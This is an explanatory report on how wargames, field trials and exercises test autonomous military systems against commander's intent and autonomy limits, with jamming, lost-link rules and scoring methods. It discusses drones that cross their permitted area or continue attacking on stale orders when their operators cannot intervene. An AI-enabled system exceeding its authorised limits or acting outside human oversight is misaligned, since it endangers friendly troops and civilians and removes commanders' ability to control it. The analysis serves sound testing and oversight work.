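# Testing human-machine teaming and autonomy limits through wargames and military exercises

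## What are wargames and military exercises, and what can they test in a human-machine team?

A wargame is a structured event in which people, or sometimes AI models, make decisions in a simulated conflict and face the consequences, but no real forces move. In a live exercise, real units take their equipment into the field against a simulated or role-played enemy. Armed forces have long used both to train officers and try out plans, and now also use them to study human-machine teams, meaning people and AI-enabled machines that share a task. In *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, Nurkin and Siegel (2023) say such a team consists of the human, the machine, the interaction between them, and the interface, meaning the screens and controls they interact through. Their definition includes planning software as well as drones and robots.

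Suppose a brigade sends a swarm of armed drones to strike a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* uses this case to illustrate a gap in US policy, which leaves unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If the enemy is also jamming the radio link, nobody at brigade headquarters can settle the question. The drones' order no longer fits the situation, but they will still do something, even if they only fly home.

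Something similar may already have happened in Ukraine. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* relays Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy's own account of ten drones that had no communications link and relied on onboard AI to find and attack Russian soldiers.

### Commander's intent, and why a machine may not grasp it

Armies had to deal with outdated orders long before they had drones. Their solution is the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end that guides subordinates when their orders no longer fit the situation. US Marine doctrine, as worded in the Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent*, allows subordinates to "depart from the original plan when the unforeseen occurs", as long as their actions stay consistent with higher commanders' aims. This is the basis of mission command,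 in which the superior provides a goal, resources and a time frame, and the subordinate chooses the method.

The US Army's *Mission Command* (2019), a doctrine manual, traces this style of command to Prussian reforms that followed Napoleon's victory at Jena. The reformers saw that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Under a 1905 US Army regulation, officers were to avoid detailed instructions when an order would be slow to arrive, and to "leave open the means to be employed". Stating the intent and leaving the means open was therefore an early remedy for bad communications, which explains its appeal to people planning to use drones where signals are jammed.

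But a trained officer can fill in much of what a written order leaves out. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), a paper by US Army researchers, describes how Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff, developed interchangeable officers who could predict one another's actions without direct communication. The US Army also wants its people to understand what the commander two levels up intends. An officer with that background who found the tanks gone might reason that the brigade wanted the road open by noon, that it is now open, and that chasing the tanks through a village would serve no purpose.

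A drone acts on its stored orders, sensor data and software. Software written as if-then rules has no rule for a case its engineers did not foresee, while software that learned from data will still produce some output. *From Tools to Teammates* (Neads, Galbreath and Farrell, 2021), which draws on interviews with 17 Australian Army officers, warns that learning systems may respond differently to identical inputs. It adds that current digital systems tend to fail abruptly at the edge of their operating range, often before the operator notices that the edge is near.

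Language models can now read a statement of intent and draft a sensible plan from it. That narrows the gap, but a commander still can't be sure that the particular model on a particular drone will understand the brigade's purpose as a captain from the same brigade would. The statement itself may also be poorly written. According to the Marine Corps Association article, a Marine staff training program has seen commanders struggle to write their intent at all.

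The Prussian tradition expected an officer to adapt to the situation as he saw it, even if that meant violating earlier directives, but few commanders would want a weapon to do the same. Commanders set autonomy limits, which restrict what a machine may do without new human approval, for example by area, time, class of target or type of action. They also issue rules of engagement, the orders on when and how to use force. They expect the machine to follow both, even in unfamiliar situations. The machine therefore has to adapt its methods without exceeding its limits, and working out how to measure this is a separate task.

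### Degrees of human control

How far the swarm may act alone depends on what control people have kept. Under prior approval, a person chooses the target and the machine carries out the attack. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US directive on autonomy in weapons, defines such a weapon as semi-autonomous. The approval may cover a specific group, such as one formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. The scattered tanks are a problem because the operator approved a formation that no longer exists.

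Under supervision with a veto, the machine selects and attacks targets itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With no supervision, it does the same but nobody can intervene. The directive classifies both as autonomous weapons because both can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Academic writers often describe the human as "in the loop" when the machine needs prior approval and "on the loop" when the human has a veto. Just Security treats these as rough equivalents of the Pentagon's terms.

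A human supervisor can veto a weapon's actions only while the communications link between them works. Jamming that link lets the weapon act unsupervised unless its lost-link behaviour, the response its makers programmed for loss of contact, stops it.

Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials often cite such a requirement. The directive calls instead for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must also complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator. A jammed swarm cannot get that input, so it must stop. But the rule helps only if the software detects that the situation has moved outside those intentions, and a drone that classifies a lone tank as part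 of the original formation will not detect this.

The same hardware can fall into different categories because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, the US definitions depend more on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets than on how sophisticated the technology is. Anduril, an American arms maker, has marketed its Altius drone as able to fly a whole mission with an operator supervising. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each attack. Testing the drone in one of these modes does not test it in the other. The categories may also change, since a White House memorandum of 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

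An AI decision aid is software that proposes or ranks options for a human who decides. Unlike these weapons, it does not itself use force. McDowell and colleagues imagine one that drafts courses of action, the plans that a staff gives its commander as options. Staff officers would correct the drafts in plain language, for instance by telling the software to keep aircraft between 800 and 1,000 metres above mountain terrain. People would make the final choice.

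The Department of Defense excludes systems that are not weapons from its directive, which on a plain reading leaves out planning software. The same task can fall on either side of that line. When software on a drone prioritizes targets, the directive treats this as a function of the weapon, but when software at headquarters does the same for a staff officer, it is advice. A bad ranking can get the wrong people killed in either case, but at headquarters a person has to act on it first, so a test of a decision aid that leaves out that person misses much of what could go wrong.

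### The kinds of event

Armed forces commonly run six kinds of event, though they mix them and use the names loosely. The events differ in who makes the choices, how much of the machine is present, and adjudication, which is the rules or judgements used to decide what happens after a player's move.

| Event | Who decides | Who adjudicates | Does the real software run? | Is there real jamming? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
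| Discussion wargame | Players, who talk through their moves | A facilitator or expert panel | Rarely; someone describes the machine | No |
| Rule-based tabletop game | Players with a map and pieces | Written rules, often with dice, and an umpire | Rarely; rules stand in for the machine | No |
| Experimental game | Players in randomly assigned versions | The same fixed rules or script for every group | Sometimes | No |
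| Computer simulation with human players | Players at workstations | Mostly computer code | Sometimes, on simulated sensor data | No; code imitates it |
| Equipment trial | Operators, within a test plan | Test staff, from instrument readings | Yes | Sometimes, on a suitable range |
| Live exercise | Commanders and units in the field | Umpires, often with electronic hit sensors | Often, though some events use stand-ins | Sometimes, within peacetime limits |

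In a discussion wargame, a facilitator might tell the brigade staff that the tanks have scattered and the link to the drones is dead, then ask what they think the drones are doing. Their answers may reveal that two officers read the same order in opposite ways, or that nobody specified what the swarm should do if its target broke up. The event costs little and needs no equipment. Its weakness is that an expert adjudicator with firm views about drones can steer the whole discussion.

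A rule-based tabletop game makes those views explicit. The swarm becomes a piece on the map with a range, a chance of finding a tank and a rule for what happens when it loses contact. Another group can replay the scenario under the same rules and compare results, or dispute a particular number in the rulebook. Both are hard to do when the outcome rests on a facilitator's hunch.

In an experimental game, researchers assign players to groups at random, as in a psychology experiment. Some groups command a swarm that needs approval for every strike, others command one that needs only supervision, and everything else stays the same. If the groups that only supervise launch far more attacks, the researchers can attribute the difference to the form of control, provided they have enough groups to rule out chance. Getting enough groups is hard because experienced officers are scarce and have little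 time, and the scenario usually has to be simple enough to repeat many times.

In a computer simulation, code moves the forces and works out who detects and hits whom, while people at workstations give the orders. Engineers can connect the drones' actual software to the simulated sensors, so that the response to the scattered tanks comes from that software instead of a designer's guess. They can also rerun the case with the tanks in other positions, which is expensive with real vehicles. The sensor data are still artificial, and may lack the smoke, foliage and lens dirt that would confuse a real camera.

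A trial is a field test run mainly to measure how particular equipment performs under chosen conditions. Test staff put vehicles on a range, scatter them on cue, transmit jamming on known frequencies and record what the drones do. This is the most direct way to learn about the machine, but the operators may be the manufacturer's own engineers, and the "enemy" vehicles follow the test plan.

In a live exercise, the people using the equipment are tired and have other tasks. The opposing side may have free play, meaning it chooses its own actions instead of following a script. Organisers still use umpires and sensors to simulate the final strike, because nobody fires live weapons at the opposing troops. They also restrict jamming, because realistic jamming can disrupt civilian aircraft and telephones.

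Neads and colleagues describe two exercises that show what this kind of testing can reveal. In one, the British Army used a new battle management system, software that plots friendly units on a digital map. Even without enemy jamming, limited bandwidth left some units in the wrong place on the screen. Officers lost trust in the display, repeatedly tried to check every position by radio, and eventually went back to paper maps.

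The other case comes from Talisman Sabre, a large exercise in Australia, in 2017. One officer recalled that a brigade commander was personally committed to the digital system, but his staff kept working in the traditional way and used the system to prepare what amounted to a slide show for him, without his realising it. Asking only whether the brigade had used the software would not have revealed this.

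### When rules stand in for the machine

What a wargame or exercise can test depends more on whether it uses the real machine or a stand-in, such as a set of rules, than on what the event is called. Nurkin and Siegel report that students at the US Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting have used wargames to explore how actual language models can help with planning. An expensive live exercise, by contrast, may use a crewed aircraft to imitate a drone.

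Suppose a designer writes this rule for the swarm: when a target scatters, roll a die, and on a six the drones attack something outside the approved group. After 60 such rolls, the record will contain about ten unauthorised attacks. We can't learn anything about real drones from that figure, because it follows from the designer's rule. But real people decide how to respond to the attacks, so their choices are evidence about how people use a machine that behaves as the rule describes. For example, the players might stop launching swarms near villages after the first stray attack, or they might carry on and blame the dice.

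Findings about how people use a machine transfer only to the extent that the game's rule for the machine's errors is realistic. Neads and colleagues note that people tolerate much less error from machines than from other people, and that lasting trust in a machine requires knowing how it works and where its limits lie. If a die roll makes the machine fail one time in six, players learn to expect steady, independent errors. They would learn something different from software that performed well 50 times and then misidentified every vehicle in the same patch of woodland, and they might well command it differently.

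*Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) explains why testing the people in a game and the machine in a separate trial, then combining the results, can mislead. It defines teaming as a feedback loop that changes the behaviour of both sides. An operator's rules of engagement restrict what a drone does, and the drone's classification of targets alters what the operator decides next. The paper contrasts this with artillery, a tool that has broadly predictable results and produces no information of its own that the gunner must account for. If each side's behaviour depends on the other's, testers have to observe the two together at some point, with the real software and typical users.

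Certification here means any formal decision that a system is fit for a stated use. Most forces have several such approvals instead of a single certificate, and each has its own rules on evidence. An exercise is not itself an approval. The Department of Defense defines fielding as operational use and excludes tests, exercises and experiments, so a weapon can take part in an exercise before officials have approved it for operations.

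## How can a commander's intent and limits on a machine be turned into a test?

Suppose the commander of the brigade with the scattered tanks had written this intent: stop the enemy tanks from blocking the northern road, so that a supply convoy can get through by noon, and keep the fighting out of the village. A captain could work from that, but a tester couldn't use it to decide whether an attack on one particular tank at 11:10 was a pass or a fail.

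### From a written order to testable parts

Test staff have to break the intent into parts they can check against a log of the drones' positions, messages and attacks. The table does this for the brigade's order, with fictional details.

| Part of the order | A testable version | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The convoy passes the road junction by 12:00 without coming under tank fire | The drones can't see the whole road, so their software may pursue a substitute, such as the number of tanks destroyed |
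| Priorities | Sparing the village comes before stopping tanks, which comes before saving drones | How much risk to the village the commander would accept to save the convoy |
| Area | A box of 4 by 3 km around the junction, minus the village and 300 m around it | Why the commander drew the edge there |
| Time window | Attacks only between 10:40 and 11:45 | Whether the commander still wants attacks if the convoy passes early |
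| Permitted targets | The tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft filmed at 10:20 | Whether a tank still belongs to the formation after driving off alone |
| Forbidden actions | No attack on a vehicle with civilians within 100 m | Every harmful act that nobody thought to list |
| When to stop or ask | Ask the operator if the formation has split up; stop if no answer comes within two minutes | Important changes that no condition describes |
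| Lost-link behaviour | After a set period of silence, break off and fly to a holding point | Whether this particular silence matters |

When a commander's order is turned into a test, the area and the time window lose the least meaning, since a map and a clock are enough to check them, while the goal and the priorities lose the most. For example, strictly ranking a village above a convoy implies that a tiny risk to one barn outweighs the loss of 30 trucks, which the commander probably doesn't mean.

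The limit on permitted targets becomes ambiguous once the tanks move. According to Just Security, letting the swarm hunt for individual tanks would arguably separate its actions from the human judgement behind the original approval, even inside a fixed search area. If the swarm then broke the laws of armed conflict, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the first target would bear responsibility. A tester might decide that a tank still belongs to the formation if a drone has tracked it continuously since 10:20. That rule is workable, but the tester would be settling a question that US policy has left open.

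The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists among the main difficulties of testing autonomous systems that requirements for their behaviour are often too broad, too narrow, subjective or untestable. "Respect the commander's intent", for example, is too broad because no one could prove a breach from the logs. A tank could escape attack by reversing under a tree if the requirement were "Attack only tanks within 40 metres of where the aircraft filmed them", which is too narrow.

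The central standard of US policy on autonomous weapons, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is too vague to serve as a test requirement. Just Security recounts that in 2016 the US Mission to the United Nations called this vagueness deliberate, because the right level of judgment varies with the environment in which the weapon operates. That may be sensible policy, but testers can't measure compliance until someone sets the level for the weapon they are testing.

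A machine that runs a language model may not need this translation, but the testers still need the table because they have to decide before the run which behaviour will pass. They can also borrow the back brief, an army routine in which a subordinate repeats the mission and its constraints to the commander before setting off. A machine's back brief will expose crude misreadings with little effort. It won't show what the machine will do once the tanks scatter, because a model can describe the right action and then take a different one.

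### What the US directive requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), makes part of this an obligation. A weapon must keep to a time, an area and other relevant constraints "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". Testing, training and doctrine must provide sufficient confidence that the weapon will meet these requirements.

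The previous version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), mentioned time but not area. Scharre (2023), in *Noteworthy*, concludes from the addition of area that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. Scharre, who led the working group behind the 2012 version, also points out that testing and training must now "provide sufficient confidence" in the required behaviour, where they once had to "ensure" it. The new wording is more realistic, since no finite number of test runs can guarantee how a system will behave. But the directive gives no figure for sufficient confidence, and leaves the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

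Testers can directly check whether a machine stayed within its time and area limits. They can check whether its actions were consistent with the commander's intent only if the commander has stated that intent, and marking an area on the map is not enough.

The directive also used to have an explicit rule for lost communications. The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons aboard uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", they would not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already chosen. Testers can easily check this by cutting the link and seeing whether the weapon attacks a target nobody chose. A weapon could still pass if it continued towards its chosen target. Just Security reports that early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could do this after losing their data link.

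The 2023 text has no such sentence. Scharre comments on the paragraph that replaced it but not on the omission. Much of the restriction survives in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which makes no exception for lost links. A weapon intended to choose new targets for itself when jammed would count as autonomous and would generally need senior approval. The result is similar, but the definition is less useful for testing because it depends on what the weapon "is intended" to do, whereas the old sentence set a design requirement that testers could check on a range. A test plan for a semi-autonomous weapon could keep that requirement as a separate criterion.

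The current rules quoted here date from January 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered annual reviews of the directive as well as the update within 90 days, so test teams need to check the wording in force. The memorandum doesn't prescribe new language for either clause, but it requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Jamming can prevent this monitoring and correction.

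### Scoring the runs

Suppose test staff fly the swarm 200 times and interrupt its communications each time. They change the orders during the interruption in 50 runs, and the old orders stay valid in the other 150.

A wrong continuation occurs when the machine carries on although it should have stopped or asked. If the swarm does this in 10 of the 50 runs with changed orders, its wrong continuation rate is 20%. A needless abort is the opposite mistake, in which the machine stops although its orders still hold. If this happens in 30 of the 150 runs with unchanged orders, the needless abort rate is also 20%. Each rate should be calculated using only the runs in which that mistake is possible. Dividing the 10 wrong continuations by all 200 runs would give a rate of only 5%, and adding another 200 runs with unchanged orders would halve that figure.

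The rate of limit violations measures how often the machine breaks an autonomy limit, for example by attacking outside the box. Testers should divide the number of violations by the number of occasions when one was a real possibility, such as when a tank sat just over the line. A hundred flights with no tank near the line are no evidence of how the swarm behaves when one is there.

The time to detect lost contact runs from the last moment a message could get through to the moment the software registers the loss. Silence alone doesn't show that the link is lost, because headquarters may have nothing to send. Engineers therefore often have the two ends exchange a short signal, called a heartbeat, at fixed intervals. If it comes every 10 seconds and the software treats the link as lost after three misses, detection takes between 20 and 30 seconds. A poor link is harder to judge, because one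 heartbeat in three may get through and reset the count while a long message with new orders never arrives.

A person has to score how far the machine deviated from the commander's intent. After the run, the commander reads the log and rates the machine's conduct, perhaps from 0 for "what I wanted" to 4 for "this defeated my purpose". A commander who already knows that the convoy arrived safely will probably be lenient, so it's better to collect the rating before revealing the outcome. Other officers can rate the same log from the same written order. If their ratings are far apart, the order was probably unclear, and the test hasn't yet shown a fault in the machine. Testers could also mix in logs from drones that people flew by hand, without telling the officers which are which, to learn how much deviation the officers tolerate from human pilots.

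These measures have to appear together, because a swarm that never attacks would score perfectly on violations and wrong continuations. The US Department of Defense's glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, not as "never engaging targets". It also defines unintended engagements to include collateral damage beyond what is consistent with the commander's intent, so US testers have to consider intent when they count failures.

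There is less agreement on how to score a human-machine team as a whole. The Department of Defense acknowledges in its guidebook that models and measures for such teams are not yet comprehensive or mature. The guidebook also does not cover decision aids that do not physically act, so it provides no ready-made scorecard for planning software. Testers could still count how many of the courses of action the software proposes break a constraint in the order, and how many of those the staff let through.

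### Obeying the limits and missing the point

Suppose one of the tanks drives onto the only bridge on the convoy's route. The tank is inside the box and was in the aircraft's film, the time is 11:10, and there are no civilians nearby. A drone destroys the tank, and the wreck blocks the bridge until evening. The log contains no violations, but the convoy doesn't get through.

A tester can add a rule against attacking tanks on bridges, but in the next run the tank may be in a narrow cutting, beside a fuel truck, or at the foot of a cliff that could collapse onto the road. A captain who knew that the road mattered would not need a rule for any of these cases. For the machine, someone has to discover each rule, unless it can infer the purpose of the attack.

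A swarm can also break an autonomy limit and save the mission. Suppose a tank 200 metres outside the box turns its gun towards the convoy, and a drone crosses the line and destroys the tank. The commander may well be delighted. But perhaps the commander had drawn the line there because a friendly patrol was on the other side, and the drone had no information about the patrol. It hit the right vehicle this time, but if it crosses lines whenever that seems useful, it will sooner or later put the patrol in danger.

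Testers should report limit violations and the commander's rating side by side, and a good rating should never cancel a violation. A combined score of, say, 85 out of 100 could describe a swarm that stayed within its limits but achieved little, or one that succeeded by breaking them, and these problems need different repairs.

### How long to act on old orders

A machine that loses contact needs a rule for how long it may keep following its last orders. The calculation below uses invented numbers for illustration.

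If the brigade changes its orders on average once every 60 minutes, and a change is equally likely in any minute however long ago the last one came, the chance that the orders are out of date after t minutes of silence is 1 − exp(−t/60). That is 15% after 10 minutes, 28% after 20 minutes and 63% after an hour.

The next step is to assign a penalty to each mistake, such as 4 units for attacking on stale orders and 1 for stopping needlessly. If p is the chance that the orders are stale, the expected penalty is 4p for attacking and 1 − p for stopping. These are equal when p is 20%, which happens after about 13 minutes of silence. A swarm that reaches its target after 20 minutes of silence should stop, since the expected penalty is 1.13 for attacking and 0.72 for stopping. After 10 minutes it should attack, since the penalties are 0.61 and 0.85.

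The result depends heavily on how bad the commander considers a stale attack compared with a needless stop. The swarm should give up after about 6 minutes if a stale attack is nine times as bad, but it can continue for about 42 minutes if the two are equally bad. Engineers can't measure this ratio on a test range because it reflects the commander's judgment, which may change from day to day.

It also affects how people should read the scores. When the swarm stops at the 13-minute mark, its orders are still valid in four cases out of five, so most of these stops will prove needless. Stopping is still the right choice, given the harm assigned to each kind of error. A contract that paid the maker for avoiding needless aborts would encourage a later cut-off, which would lead to more attacks on stale orders.

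In the brigade's case, the situation changed while the order stayed the same. The formula can cover both kinds of change if the 60-minute figure stands for the average time until either the situation or the order changes. That figure would then have to be much lower, because tank crews who expect an air attack scatter faster than a staff can rewrite an order.

The weakest assumption is that the silence starts at a moment unrelated to any change of orders, because an enemy can link the two. Radio traffic from a headquarters may surge when it issues new orders, and an enemy listening for that surge can begin jamming at once. The enemy can also cause the change of orders by driving the tanks into the village, then jam the message that calls off the drones.

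Suppose one silence in ten begins this way, exactly as the orders change, and the others begin by chance. The chance of stale orders is then 10% at the start and reaches 20% after about 7 minutes instead of 13. If one silence in five begins this way, the swarm should stop as soon as it loses contact. But if the swarm always does that, any enemy with a jammer can send it home.

The best cut-off thus depends on the enemy's habits, which the enemy can change after learning the cut-off. Test staff who interrupt the link at random moments recreate the conditions under which 13 minutes is correct. They would confirm the setting without testing it against an enemy who has adapted to it.

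### Meaningful human command

One response to the vulnerability of communication links is to design systems that can work without them. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose that people should command autonomous machines much as they command subordinates. They contrast this with meaningful human control, a popular standard in the international debate, which they define as a human operator directly overseeing a system and being able to intervene. They argue that such supervision needs a steady link, which the enemy can disrupt, and gives up the speed that makes autonomy attractive. It also fits badly with how armed forces assign responsibility through the chain of command.

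Under the proposal by Hepworth and colleagues, the commander gives the machine an intent and a set of limits. The machine then chooses its own method within a range of behaviour certified beforehand, and people remain accountable for the mission. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that Devitt had already used the phrase in 2023 for a different scheme, in which commanders write advance directives for a weapon much as patients do for their medical care.

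In a fictional example, a soldier lies unconscious after an attack, and enemy air defences rule out evacuation by air. The commander instead gives an uncrewed ground vehicle a spoken order. The vehicle offers three routes: a fast one across open ground, a partly covered one with a risk of obstacles, and a slow, well-hidden one over steep terrain. The commander picks the partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. It must report back if its exposure to detection rises above nominal limits. If leaving the planned route would add more than 5% to the expected travel time, it must notify the commander with a recommendation.

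On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down, adding 2–3% to the journey. It reports this, and the commander agrees. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way around it adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message about the detour, detects that the message has not arrived, and sets off without waiting. The commander receives the message partway through the detour and approves the change. Hepworth and colleagues count this as mission command working as it would between people.

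A tester would have trouble scoring the vehicle's behavior. The commander's order was to send a notification, which the vehicle tried to do, but in the story 5% is a ceiling that the vehicle needed permission to exceed. Depending on the reading, the vehicle either complied as far as it could or broke an autonomy limit. The commander also gave no instruction for a lost link. It is unclear whether the 7% includes the earlier slowdown, or whether a string of 3% delays would ever have triggered a report.

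The calculation about stale orders helps explain why carrying on was probably still the right choice. Attacking on old orders was the worse mistake for the swarm, but stopping may be the worse mistake for a vehicle carrying a wounded soldier. If a needless stop is four times as bad as acting on stale orders, the vehicle should continue until the chance of stale orders reaches 80%, which takes about 97 minutes instead of 13. The evacuation is therefore an easy case for giving a machine more freedom when it loses contact, but a poor guide to armed machines, which fall under the directive's stop-or-ask rule. There is room for doubt even in this case, because the soldier was stable and the vehicle might have had time to back up and look for a signal.

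No experiment supports the proposal. The story assumes that people trained, evaluated and certified the vehicle for such missions in the preceding months, but working out how to do that is the difficult part. Hepworth and colleagues accept that intent must be encoded in a form a machine can act on, and suggest that Onto4MAT, a formal vocabulary for roles, constraints and decisions in human-machine teams, could provide the encoding. They also report that research on shared understanding has measured only the human side, mostly through questionnaires, and that nobody has properly defined a machine's understanding, let alone measured it.

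They nevertheless answer "yes" to whether commander's intent can apply to machines, a question Bunker had answered "yes and no" in 2020. They base this on recent progress in AI, their reading of the literature and lessons from the story. The progress is real, but the story isn't evidence that an actual vehicle would succeed, because its writers chose the outcome.

It would still make a good script for a trial. Test staff could lay out the route on a range, put a dummy in the vehicle and vary one thing at a time. They might lengthen the detour from 7% to 20% and then 60% to find out where the vehicle stops deciding alone, make the casualty's condition worse, or send the detour through an area the commander closed after contact ended. In some runs the commander should refuse the detour, to see whether the vehicle turns back. An opposing player could fell the tree, jam the link and wait beside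 the only way around.

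## What happens when the link to the operator is jammed or lost?

Researchers can study jamming without a radio by writing it into the rules of a game. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) did this at RAND, an American research institute, by adapting a commercial tabletop wargame. They changed its rules and its engagement statistics, the numbers that determine the results of combat, to cover robotic vehicles and some of the ways an enemy could interfere with them.

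In the game, a US company fought a Russian one. MilitarySpot, a military news site, reports that it was set in the Baltic states in the 2030s, with the Americans attacking a rifle company in a covered and concealed position. According to Charter 97's *Russia Fails First Robotic Ground Assault*, a summary of a Forbes article, the Americans had 11 robotic vehicles, four tanks and 11 infantry fighting vehicles.

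Participants played the scenario twice. In the baseline game, people drove the robots by radio from crewed control vehicles. Each control vehicle could handle two robots at most, needed a direct line of sight to them, and lost control of them during an electronic attack. In the AI game, the robots were fully autonomous, and other vehicles had AI that gave their crews a better picture of the battlefield.

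Under the baseline rules, the robots depended on radio links, and the Russian side easily exploited this. It placed backpack jammers on the ground before the battle, which "substantially limited" the Americans' use of their robots, according to the passages of RAND's report that Charter 97 reproduces. Hills and woods had a similar effect by blocking the line of sight. The American advance slowed because commanders had to keep positioning vehicles to maintain the radio links.

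A Russian player without a jammer could shoot at the control vehicle instead. Destroying it effectively disables its robots, as Keller (2021) points out in *Armored combat vehicles experts seek to determine if expensive unmanned tanks are …*. At two robots per control vehicle, the Americans needed at least six control vehicles for their 11 robots, and a single shot could disable a control vehicle and both its robots.

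The scenario probably favored jamming. Tarraf and colleagues note that the Russians could stay in place because reconnaissance and artillery were relatively limited. A company that has to move every few minutes to avoid shellfire gets less use out of jammers it hid the night before. With more artillery in the game, remote control might have looked somewhat better.

Players used the robots as armed scouts, and often explicitly as bait. A defender who fires at a robot reveals his position, and the attacker loses no crew. This finding concerns human choices, so it doesn't depend on the AI being real, but it does depend on the price of a robot in the game. A commander who had to explain the loss of an expensive vehicle might be less willing to risk it.

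The autonomous vehicles coped with jamming better than the remotely operated ones because the designers assumed they would. Tarraf and colleagues call the AI capabilities "postulated", and the experiment tested no physical autonomous vehicles. The difference between the two games also can't show how much autonomy alone contributed, because each game was played only once, and the players discussed the robots' limitations throughout and changed their tactics as they learned.

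The baseline rules have better support. Breaking Defense describes a real trial at Fort Irwin, California, in which five soldiers in a trailing vehicle controlled two robotic combat vehicles and had to stay close enough to keep the radio link. Brigadier General Geoffrey Norman, who had directed the Army's work on such vehicles, said that control vehicles within range of direct fire were "very vulnerable". RAND's players found something close to this in their tabletop game. The Army now wants to remove the need to stay close. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Army chose four companies in July 2026 to build prototypes that can clear minefields under fire, under autonomous control beyond the line of sight, and plans an assessment for early 2027.

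Charter 97 also connects the game to a Russian assault near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in which at least two small tracked robots with grenade launchers attacked a Ukrainian brigade and were stopped. The article's claim that the robots were radio-controlled is an inference, and it offers no evidence that jamming stopped them. Accurate fire may have stopped them instead.

### Attacks on real vehicles

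Jamming can cut the link to the operator, but it can also block satellite navigation or the signals that machines in a group send one another. A machine may cope with one of these losses but not another.

Anduril sent about 40 of its Ghost drones, small reconnaissance helicopters, to Ukraine early in the war, according to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the first model struggled against Russian electronic warfare. One person with direct knowledge said the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could disrupt flight plans. Anduril replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming at the time, and that the model it delivered in December 2023 had fixed those problems.

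Losing navigation can cause a drone to break its autonomy limits as well as miss its destination. If its position estimate is off by 500 metres, the drone can leave the permitted area while its own log shows it inside. Testers who jam satellite navigation therefore need a separate record of where the drone went, for example from radar or cameras on the range.

In late 2023, Australia, Britain and the United States ran the Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in a Contested Environment (TORVICE) trial in South Australia under AUKUS, their defence partnership. The Australian Department of Defence (2024) says that unarmed British and American robotic vehicles stood in for autonomous missile launchers and other uncrewed ground vehicles. Australian scientists attacked the vehicles with electronic warfare, lasers aimed at their optical sensors, and interference with their positioning, navigation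 and timing.

One strength of the design is that one country's scientists attacked vehicles that two other countries had brought, so the builders weren't testing their own work. Another is that the vehicles had both missions to complete and a network to keep connected, so the attackers could try to disrupt either. Dstl's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration*, the official British account, adds that the vehicles carried out "a large number of missions", including route reconnaissance, while under attack.

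The trial was well designed, but neither government says how many of those missions succeeded, how often a vehicle stopped, or whether any vehicle left its route. The Australian announcement calls the trial a successful demonstration and quotes an American official on "rigorous red teaming", deliberate attempts to find weaknesses. But a trial like this could be a success because it found 20 faults. Breaking Defense's *AUKUS nations take aim at robotic ground vehicles* noted that the official statement didn't even specify the types of vehicle. The three governments have good reason to keep details of successful attacks from an enemy.

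### Aircraft that carried on alone

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, reported more about its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme, whose software let a group of drones share information and divide a mission among themselves. DARPA tested the software at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, and the published accounts are DARPA's own.

DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes a three-week test series with up to six real aircraft and 24 virtual ones. A human mission commander gave the aircraft objectives and supervised them at first. Testers then degraded or denied communications for extended periods, and in some scenarios denied satellite navigation too. The aircraft had to search for both planned targets and targets that appeared during the mission, all protected by simulated air defences, and engage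 them in simulation. DARPA says that the aircraft "retained mission plan intent" and accomplished their objectives without live human direction.

In a final demonstration in February 2019, six Tigershark drones flew with as many as 14 virtual aircraft. Raytheon supplied the software, and a system from Johns Hopkins University generated virtual targets, threats and countermeasures. The team made four runs. DARPA (2019) reports that the aircraft met their objectives without communications or satellite navigation.

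These are the clearest public cases of machines that lost contact with their operator and continued. They also show what changes when engineers replace a simple lost-link behaviour with one that adapts. Before CODE, according to DARPA, a drone that lost contact would revert to its last programmed mission. The operator still knew roughly where it was going. With CODE, the aircraft could respond to new threats and targets, so the operator would know what the aircraft were trying to achieve but much less about where they were or what they were about to attack.

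The "mission plan intent" that the aircraft retained dated from when they lost contact. DARPA describes new targets and threats but no run in which the commander changed the orders while contact was lost. Continuing the mission could be wrong only in such a run, so without one, a drone that always continues would appear to perform perfectly.

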